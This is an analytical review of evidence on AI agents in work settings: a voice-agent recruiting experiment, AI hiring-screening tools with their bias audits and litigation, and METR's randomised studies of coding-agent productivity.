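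The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows that the agent's hires were no more likely to stay once they had started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that they were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including many who never started. The whole gain in retention comes from more people starting. About two-thirds of the extra starts come from the extra offers. The rest come from the agent's applicants being more likely to start after an offer, perhaps because the agent asked about commuting and shifts in more of its interviews.

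In the August 2025 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel judged the hires by whether they started and stayed. The July 2026 version (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the hires were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that this finding is limited because PSG had performance records for only some of the hires and the three measures of productivity covered different sets of workers. None of the measures showed a significant or sizeable difference. The review also reports that the gain in retention was revised from 17% to 18%.

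Similar averages don't prove that the extra hires were as good as the rest. Only about 15% of the agent's hires were extra, meaning PSG would not have hired them at the recruiters' rate. If those people had been 20 percentage points less likely to stay, retention among all the agent's hires would have fallen by three points, about the smallest drop the experiment could have distinguished from chance. The productivity data cover fewer people, so a larger gap could have gone undetected.

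The researchers were also not fully independent of PSG. PSG supplied the data and set the size of each group, though it took no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's Chief AI Economist and agreed to a further five-year research partnership with the company.

### Why the agent's applicants got more offers

Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that the agent collected better information. Recruiters drift from the interview guide in different directions, whereas the agent adapts its questions to the applicant and then returns to the guide. The 2026 version calls this "controlled variance". *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog post about a version from January 2026, reports that the agent covered 45% of the guide's topics and recruiters covered 38%. The agent's questions were also closer to the guide's (a similarity of 0.59, against 0.43),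 and it kept to a steadier order of topics (a correlation of 0.53, against 0.33). These figures are well below 1, so the agent was not just reading a script.

Applicants also talked differently to the agent. In the recruiters' own interviews, offers were more common when there were more exchanges and the applicant used a richer vocabulary, and rarer when the applicant asked many questions or often made listening sounds such as "uh-huh". The agent's interviews had more exchanges and richer vocabulary, with fewer questions and listening sounds from applicants. But these patterns only show which applicants recruiters liked, not which would be good at the job, and people may have less reason to say "uh-huh" to a machine.

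A language model sorted the transcripts by how each interview went, so these shares are rough.

| | Recruiter | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (at least eight topics, natural ending) | 39% | 42% |
| Ended early because the applicant failed a requirement | 25% | 7% |
| Applicant unavailable | 9% | 14% |
| Applicant unresponsive or uninterested | 7% | 12% |
| Telephone fault | 10% | 11% |
| Agent crashed | – | 7% |
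| Applicant refused to talk to an AI | – | 5% |
| Other | 11% | 1% |

The agent and the recruiters differed most in when they ended interviews. Recruiters ended a quarter of theirs because the applicant failed a requirement, for instance by living too far away, and the agent rarely did. Some of the agent's wider coverage therefore comes from continuing interviews that a recruiter would have ended. Excluding interviews that ended for this reason, 52% of the recruiters' interviews were comprehensive, compared with 45% of the agent's, mainly because the agent lost so many to crashes and refusals.

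Continuing the interview might still have been an advantage. A recruiter who ends a call after two minutes has decided on two minutes of evidence, while the agent leaves the decision to someone who can review a longer conversation. The scores fit this explanation. At PSG's walk-in centres, where recruiters had to record a score for every interview, the average was 1.90 for recruiters' interviews and 2.01 for the agent's. The whole difference came from recruiters giving the agent's interviews fewer 1s and more 2s. The agent's applicants also did slightly worse on the English test (3.15 out of 6, against 3.24), as one would expect if more of the weaker applicants reached it. So recruiters may have been rejecting some adequate applicants too quickly.

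Speed could also explain part of the gain. PSG's applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once, and the agent can interview them as soon as they get the invitation. Only about 20% of applicants completed an interview in an ordinary month, according to *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, the plan Jabarian and Henkel (2025) filed before the experiment. An agent that interviewed a few more applicants would raise the number of offers even if its interviews were no better than a recruiter's.

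The design also changed both who conducted the interview and whether the judge had taken part in it. Recruiters judged their own interviews in one condition and the agent's in the other. A recruiter who has just had an awkward call may mark it down more than a colleague reading the transcript would. PSG could have separated this from the effect of the agent by adding a group in which recruiters judged interviews that other recruiters had conducted.

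### How recruiters used the agent's interviews

After the experiment, Jabarian and Henkel asked 173 of PSG's recruiters to predict its results. Most (61%) expected the agent's interviews to be of lower quality, and 48% expected its hires to be less likely to stay. Only 15% correctly predicted that applicants it interviewed would get more offers. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain these low expectations, because 133 of the 173 had already evaluated interviews by the agent.

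Recruiters gave the agent's interviews better scores than their own but relied on those scores less when deciding whether to offer a job. A score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of an offer that was 9 percentage points higher for interviews recruiters had conducted themselves, and about 4 points higher for the agent's. Recruiters relied more on the English test after the agent's interviews, with the corresponding figure rising from 11 points to 14. After adjustment for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs, the interview figures are closer, at 10 points for recruiters' interviews and 7 for the agent's.

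This doesn't fit easily with the idea that the agent collected better information, which would have given recruiters reason to rely on its interviews more. They may not have realised how good the interviews were. The shift was concentrated among recruiters who said they valued interviews more than tests, which suggests that they trusted an interview less when they hadn't done it themselves. But the scores may also have been less informative. If recruiters gave a 2 to many applicants whom they would have given a 1 after talking to them, a 2 would separate good applicants from poor ones less well.

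The agent made the interviews more uniform, but recruiters' decisions still varied a lot. Some recruiters made offers much more often than others, and those who made more offers after their own interviews also tended to make more after the agent's (a correlation of 0.87 among the 61 recruiters who had reviewed enough of both). Some of this variation reflects differences between cities and jobs, but an applicant's chances probably also depended on which recruiter reviewed the interview.

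### How applicants reacted

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer and did so, 78% chose the agent. One reason was probably that they could be interviewed whenever they liked. The way PSG asked the question may have been another. If online applicants didn't choose in time, the agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. In that group 82% chose the agent, compared with 69% at the walk-in centres, where a recruiter asked.

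The applicants who preferred a person did better on both tests than those who chose the agent. They averaged 3.37 out of 6 in English, against 3.14, and 49.8 out of 100 in reasoning, against 47.5. The gaps are small, but they would matter to an employer worried about putting off its strongest candidates.

Applicants gave similar ratings when asked how likely they were to recommend PSG to a friend, averaging 8.97 out of 10 after an interview with the agent and 8.84 after one with a recruiter. That difference could easily be chance. They found the agent less natural than a recruiter, and they accepted job offers slightly less often after its interviews (92% against 94%), though that difference could also be chance.

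Applicants were less likely to report gender discrimination after an interview with the agent (3.3%) than after one with a recruiter (6.0%). The recruiter figure represents only 22 people, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. These reports describe how the interview felt to applicants, not whether the hiring decisions, which people made in both groups, were fair.

Only 14% of the applicants PSG invited to take the survey completed it, and those who had hung up on the agent were probably less likely to do so. PSG lost about one in eight of the agent's interviews because 5% of applicants refused to talk to an AI and another 7% had interviews that crashed, problems that don't arise with a recruiter. The offer rates already account for these losses because Jabarian and Henkel counted those applicants in the agent's group.

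The promise that a person would make the decision may have helped reassure applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which people thought better of an employer when a manager reviewed a rejection by an AI. PSG made the promise to everyone, so its experiment can't show how applicants would have reacted to an agent that also made the hiring decision.

### Time saved and time moved

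The agent conducts the interviews, but recruiters still have to review them. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants could book interviews sooner with the agent, but recruiters took about twice as long to review each one. It isn't clear whether recruiters spent twice as long working on the reviews or only took twice as long to finish them. Jabarian and Henkel describe the agent as moving the queue from the interview stage to the evaluation stage, which suggests that at least some of the extra time was spent waiting.

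If recruiters did spend twice as long reviewing the agent's interviews as their own, the time saved depends on how long a review takes. Suppose an interview lasts 15 minutes and a recruiter needs 5 minutes to review one they conducted. Reviewing the agent's interview would take 10 minutes, so the recruiter's time per applicant falls from 20 minutes to 10. If reviewing their own interview takes 15 minutes, the recruiter spends 30 minutes either way and saves nothing. Longer reviews of the agent's interviews would not be surprising, because recruiters remember much of the interviews they conduct.

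PSG would also lose the time that recruiters save by ending hopeless interviews early, unless its agent learned to do the same. A minute of the agent's time presumably costs less than a recruiter's, but a person still has to look at each long transcript.

### Skilled jobs, other countries and applicants with AI

Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice agents are probably best suited, for now, to high-volume, structured roles. PSG's jobs fit that description very well. Its clients always need more staff, so a recruiter only has to decide whether an applicant is good enough, and finding more adequate applicants helps. An employer with a single vacancy has to choose the best applicant, so ten more acceptable candidates per thousand would be of little use to it. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent's interviews help recruiters rank applicants.

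Interviews for skilled jobs also demand more of the interviewer. An agent interviewing an engineer about a failed project would have to notice when an explanation doesn't make sense, which is much harder than noticing that it hasn't yet asked about night shifts. This is harder for human interviewers too, and a recruiter without technical training might do no better than the agent.

Reactions may well differ between countries. Among the applicants PSG surveyed, 47% thought AI would affect them positively at work and only 19% negatively, and those who expected to benefit were more likely to choose the agent. By contrast, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 survey of 438 people in China and Pakistan that linked the experience of AI video interviews to less perceived transparency and less interest in the job. None of those people had been randomly assigned to a human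 interviewer, so the survey can't show that the AI caused these reactions.

Applicants' own use of AI could weaken the result most. The experiment took place in the spring of 2025, and an applicant on the phone can now have a language model listen to the questions and write answers to read aloud. Jabarian and Henkel mention reading from a script among the tricks an interviewing agent has to withstand. The features associated with job offers in their transcripts, such as a rich vocabulary and complex sentences, are easy for a language model to produce. An agent that asks predictable questions in a steady order may also be easier to prepare for.

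The English test would catch some of these applicants if they took it without help. Detailed follow-up questions about an applicant's past might catch others, since a model has no information about what happened in her last job, though it can make up a plausible answer. A company could test this by having some mock applicants use AI and others not, then checking whether recruiters score the two groups differently after interviews with the agent and after interviews with a colleague.

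## Can agents judge who should be hired?

PSG's agent interviewed applicants but left recruiters to decide whom to hire. Other AI tools score and rank applicants, and their accuracy is much harder to check because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. In the best experiment so far, an AI tool's interview scores predicted who would find a new job somewhat better than recruiters' scores did. Some tests of language models have found racial or gender bias, though not always against the same groups, and others have found none. Recruiters seem to only partly correct biased recommendations.

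Most of these tools read an application and return a score without choosing any steps, so they are not agents in the full sense. But an agent that screened applicants would have to make the same judgement.

### What an employer never learns

Microsoft's graders could open every reported email, including the ones its agent had classified as harmless, but an employer can't see how the people it turned down would have done the job.

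Suppose a tool scores 200 applicants and a company hires the 40 with the highest scores. A year later, 30 of the 40 are doing well. This 75% success rate doesn't show whether the tool helped, because we don't know how well the other 160 applicants would have done.

| Rejected applicants who would have done well | Good hires if the company had picked 40 at random | How useful the tool was |
|---|---|---|
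| 20 of 160 | 10 | Very useful |
| 120 of 160 | 30 | No better than chance |
| 140 of 160 | 34 | Worse than chance |

The company's records look the same in all three cases, and the tool's precision is 75% in each. Its recall ranges from 60% in the first row to 18% in the last, but the company can't calculate recall without knowing about the people it rejected.

The same blind spot can hide bias. If the tool marks down everyone with a gap in their employment, the company hires none of them and never learns that some could have done the job. A new tool trained on the company's successful employees would probably mark down applicants with gaps too. Anthony May, a lawyer quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, gives the example of a company whose executives all went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse.

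An employer could find out more by hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random, but few employers would want to. A more practical method is to compare how candidates from two screening methods do in a final interview. micro1, which sells an AI interviewer, describes such a trial in *Better Together* (2025). It randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for junior developer jobs to a résumé screen or an AI interview of up to 40 minutes. Recruiters decided who advanced from the AI interview using only the AI's report, and the final interviewers didn't know how a candidate had been screened. They passed 54% of the candidates from the AI interview and 34% of those from the résumé screen.

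That is a fair comparison of the candidates who got through, but it doesn't show how many good ones each route rejected. It also compares a long interview with a résumé, so the AI may have done better only because it had more information.

### How recorded interviews changed who applied

A third method is to follow all the applicants, whatever their scores, and see how they do elsewhere. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) used this method in an experiment led from Monash University. In April 2024, the researchers began advertising three real jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. They randomly assigned each of the 3,296 applicants to one of three next steps.

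| Next step | Applicants | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest (control group) | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview, with no interviewer present | 2,535 | 40% |

Applicants in the recorded interviews had up to two minutes to answer each of five standard questions, and the live interviewer read out the same questions. The control group only had to click a link, so some of the drop comes from the effort of an interview. The live group is a better comparison, and although it was small, the 28-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

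The researchers also varied whether applicants recorded video or only audio, and whether they were told that an AI or the hiring team would assess them. Video lowered completion by 6 points compared with audio. Telling applicants that an AI would assess them lowered it by 3 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the applicants who dropped out therefore seem to have objected to the recorded format rather than the AI.

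Strong applicants dropped out too. Among the tenth with the best CV scores, 92% of the control group continued, while 44% of those asked to record an interview completed it. The drop was about the same for everyone else, so the recorded interviews roughly halved the pool without improving it.

In the control group, women were as likely as men to continue. But they were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The researchers found no such pattern for race.

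To find out why people dropped out, researchers described either a live or a recorded interview to 606 people with suitable skills. Those who read about the recorded interview thought more applicants had been invited (35%, against 21% for the live interview), which would lower their own chances. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 against 7.8 for the live interview. The invitations were imagined, but both beliefs are plausible reasons for real applicants to drop out.

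### Where the recruiters and the AI disagreed

Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the 1,019 recorded interviews on the same criteria. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool used only the transcripts. The tool's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the recruiters' scores, lower than the correlation of 0.66 among the recruiters on a sample of 100 candidates that all four scored.

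Some of the disagreement followed gender and race. The table shows who would have reached a shortlist of the top quarter.

| | Everyone interviewed | Recruiters' shortlist | AI tool's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Under-represented minorities (nearly all Black or Hispanic) | 32% | 30% | 37% |

Avery and colleagues also report a wider gap in the top tenth, where the tool's shortlist was 42% male. But the recruiters gave so many candidates the same score that their top tenth and top quarter have the same cut-off, so the top quarter is the fairer comparison.

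The recruiters' shortlist looks more like the pool of candidates than the tool's does. On average, the tool scored women a quarter of a standard deviation above men. The recruiters scored men about a tenth of a standard deviation above women, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't prove that the tool was unfair to men. More women than men had dropped out, and if the women who remained were unusually determined, they may have given better answers. The shortlists alone don't show whose scores were more accurate.

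### What happened to the applicants

A year after the applications, the researchers found about 80% of the candidates on LinkedIn. The table shows how much more likely a candidate was to have each outcome if their score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | AI tool's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role (about 44% of candidates) | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Found work, if unemployed when they applied (about 46%) | +7.9 points | +1.2 points (could be chance) |
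| Has a senior job title (about 42%) | +6.1 points | −1.2 points (could be chance) |

The tool did better than the recruiters on all three outcomes, and this evidence avoids the blind spot because it includes candidates with low scores. But the tool's score explained only 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' score 0.6%. The evidence that the tool predicted new jobs better is weak (significant only at the 10% level). The evidence is stronger for senior titles, but the researchers hadn't registered that outcome in advance, and a candidate may have held a senior title before the interview.

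Being hired also doesn't show that a candidate is good at the job. The platform's customers included over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies. If the candidates' later employers used the same tool or a similar one, a high score would predict job offers even if it measured nothing useful.

The recruiters' scores had clear weaknesses. Their scores for later questions had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first, against about 0.5 for the tool. Candidates who answer one question well may also answer the others well, but the recruiters' later scores added almost nothing to the prediction of who found a job. This suggests that they formed an impression early and kept to it. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5. Their scoring also varied with the time of day, and the scores they gave late in the day were less predictive.

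The comparison was a little unfair to the recruiters. Most candidates got a score from only one recruiter, whereas the tool had learned from 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. This probably cancelled out some of the raters' individual quirks. Averaging several recruiters' scores would do the same, so an employer that could afford a panel might get much of the tool's advantage without using it.

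The tool uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 far less capable than the models in today's agents. A current model might judge answers better, but it might also have different biases.

### Bias in the models that screen applicants

Researchers usually test for bias by sending pairs of applications that are identical apart from the name. In the largest recent study of human employers, 108 big American companies received about 83,000 applications and called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

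*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave the same kind of test to 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to have a phone call with the applicant. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear racial gap. Two of those nine gaps could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no gap on race or gender.

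A gap of three points means that out of 100 pairs of otherwise identical applicants, about three more Black applicants than White applicants would get a call. The effect on any one applicant is small, but an employer that screened 100,000 people with the same model would apply the same bias to all of them, while the different biases of human recruiters might partly cancel out.

Gao and colleagues attribute the change to newer training methods, which is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023. They also used a single prompt and had the models judge applicants one at a time, without explanation. Some models had reasoning switched off. A tool that ranks hundreds of applicants against each other might behave differently.

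*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a September 2026 study, provides contrary evidence. It tested six models that anyone can download, varying the wording of the job advert. When the advert used assertive language, the models recommended women less strongly, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference). Wording that stressed co-operation partly reversed this effect. Language that hinted that some groups were unwelcome lowered the scores of non-White applicants, with a larger effect of 0.65 to 0.76 on the same scale.

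The two studies may not conflict. In the second, the bias came mainly from a label stating the applicant's gender or race. Gao and colleagues gave the model only a name, which is closer to a real application. Real adverts can still contain the kind of wording that caused problems in the second study, so an employer has reason to test its adverts as well as its model.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the way researchers test for hiring bias can change the same model's result as much as the applicant's race or gender does. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no detectable bias, but according to Gao and colleagues, the study used real résumés that also differed in education and experience, which makes it hard to isolate a small effect of the applicant's name. Whether or not a test finds bias, an employer can't safely assume that the result applies to a different model, prompt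 or set of applicants.

### Whether recruiters correct a biased recommendation

Employers that use these tools usually leave the decision to a person, who might notice and correct a bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers some evidence that people do make shortlists fairer. It scores how fairly shortlists treated men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.70, and the candidates that recruiters picked from them scored about 0.8. The fairest shortlists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations scored slightly lower than those who used them, though the two groups may have been filling different kinds of job.

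The recruiters therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. But *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), an experiment on résumé screening, reports that biased recommendations from a language model changed people's hiring decisions and limited their autonomy. Similarly, analysts in Microsoft's experiment often accepted the agent's wrong verdicts on emails. Recruiters may have even less chance of noticing an error, because a good candidate's low score doesn't look like a mistake in the way that a phishing email might on a second reading.

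A recruiter who judges candidates fairly can still pass on a screening tool's bias. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, all equally qualified, and the tool recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A recruiter reads those 100 applications and picks 20 without regard to gender. On average, 12 will be men and 8 women, the same proportions as in the tool's list. To correct the bias, the recruiter would have to read some of the 300 applications that weren't recommended, which would use up some of the time the tool saved.

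A company could test this by secretly moving some strong applicants down the tool's list and counting how many its recruiters find. Bono tested Microsoft's analysts in a similar way by planting errors, but the company would also have to make sure the applicants it moved didn't lose their chance of a job.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems used in recruitment as high-risk. Their makers will have to assess them against the Act's requirements and monitor them in use, and a person must be able to oversee them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, and those for hiring systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Human oversight won't do much about a biased shortlist if the person reads only the applications that the tool recommends.

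The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in hiring, so applicants rely on older discrimination laws. The main test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against a company that sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. He says that companies using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with the job advert, another rates how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third searches past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters.

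Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody meant it to. A 2025 executive order restricts the federal employment regulator's use of that theory, but private plaintiffs can still rely on it, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In June 2026 Lin also rejected Workday's argument that California's law doesn't cover applicants outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

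The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the current dispute is about who can sue together. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent applicants in claims about race, sex and disability, a group that Workday says could number in the millions. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and to break up the age group. If she breaks it up, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

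Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Rejection rates would be more informative. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained from Workday doesn't include applicants' ages.

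New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). An auditor can compare how often a tool recommends men and women without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. But these rates, whether or not they are equal, don't show whether the tool picks the right men and women.

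Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's law SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Mills describes this as the strictest such rule in any state. An employer there can't blame its screening software for a discriminatory rejection, much as Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot for a false answer about fares.

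## Do coding agents save developers time?

A developer who finishes a task with an agent can't know how long it would have taken without one, but randomised experiments can estimate the difference. In the best such experiment, AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. A second experiment later that year suggested that AI had begun to save them time, but the result was unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI. Larger studies show that developers with agents write far more code but finish only slightly more software.

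### Experienced developers in early 2025

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran both experiments. For the first, it recruited 16 open-source developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor code editor.

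Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. At those averages, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developer would believe that AI had saved about 30 minutes.

The study suggests several likely causes of the slowdown, which Willison reproduces in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. Developers also found that the AI didn't use the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. Banstola and colleagues saw the same problem when their agent sorted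 security alerts.

Willison suspects that inexperience with the tools mattered most, since 56% of the developers had never used Cursor, and the one developer with more than 50 hours' practice worked faster with it. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, replied that other studies had found time savings among developers with no more practice than these. He also pointed out that developers experienced with AI may have become worse at working without it, so an experiment would show a bigger benefit even if the AI were no better.

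### Why the second experiment is unreliable

METR began again in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time a task took when AI was allowed:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
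| Second study, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second study include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to join a study that required them to do some of their work without AI. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI.

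Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had also left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, with AI saving 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. If she submits only the first six, the measured saving is 5%, while the true saving across all ten is 27%. This is a selection effect, in which the way people or tasks get into a study changes its result.

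METR judged the other problems to be smaller. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the longest, work without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

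METR concludes that its estimates of time saved are probably too low and that AI likely saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. Selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers may include the heaviest AI users.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's published data, tries to estimate the error. It finds that AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample, with savings of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD gets a saving of roughly 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have gained about as much as the best cases in the sample. These assumptions are deliberately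 chosen to give a high figure, but the calculation can't account for tasks unlike any that developers submitted, such as the one that would have taken 20 hours by hand.

### What developers report

METR's next results came from a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, conducted between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much AI had increased the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

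Speedups can be larger than the gain in value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive chart of her data in ten minutes. The chart would have taken her a day by hand, but she would not have made it without the agent, so the agent has not saved her a day.

Even the lower figures may be too high. If the respondents overestimated by the same 40 percentage points as the developers in the first experiment, tasks they reported doing three times as fast would take about 27% less time, not 67% less, which is 1.4 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using newer tools. METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them,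 and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well have been unusually keen on AI.

The gap between individual and collective speed appears even larger in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. METR's estimate is hard to check because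 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### More code, slightly more software

Records of developers' output avoid the problem of relying on self-reports. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. The first suggests code as the developer types, the second is an agent that edits code while the developer watches, and the third is an agent that works alone and returns a finished change.

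Developers who had adopted all three produced much more at the early stages of the work than at the later ones.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

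Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. A release can contain any number of changes, so the amount of software released may have grown by more than 30%. But the study also covers four large app stores, where the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 while total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. Many of the extra apps reach almost nobody. It isn't clear from the data whether these apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

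The evidence is weaker because developers chose when to adopt each tool. Someone might adopt an agent just before starting a big project, and some of the extra code would then come from the project itself. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues compare each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, and they find no such increase after people adopt coding tools without AI. Still, they estimate that the first generation of AI tools raised commits by about 40%, while earlier field experiments suggest about 26%, so their estimates for later generations could also be too high.

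*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds a similar pattern inside companies. It uses the work records of 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted agents earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. They also completed slightly more tasks, but that increase could be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The gains in code are smaller than those on GitHub partly because some engineers at firms that adopt agents don't use them.

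The extra code was delayed in review, where a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared program. Reviewers wrote more comments and sent more changes back for revision, and the average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The curl project had the same difficulty with AI-written bug reports.

### When writing code is a third of the work

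Suppose a new feature takes 30 hours. The team spends ten deciding what to build and designing it, ten writing the code, and ten reviewing, testing and releasing it. An agent speeds up only the ten hours spent writing code.

| Writing speed | Writing | Everything else | Total | Extra features in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours | – |
| Twice as fast | 5 hours | 20 hours | 25 hours | 20% |
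| Ten times as fast | 1 hour | 20 hours | 21 hours | 43% |
| Instant | 0 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 50% |
| Twice as fast, but checking takes half as long again | 5 hours | 25 hours | 30 hours | None |

If writing code takes a third of the team's time, an agent that wrote it instantly would still leave two-thirds of the work, so the team could deliver at most 50% more. The last row shows how easily slower checking cancels the gain. A third is a plausible share, since the blogger Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the whole process. For someone building a small tool for herself, with no colleagues or reviewer, writing code could be most of the work, and an agent would save much more.

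Demirer and colleagues model the same idea formally. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. If a 1% increase in code would at first raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, their formula implies that unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also put more effort into that stage.

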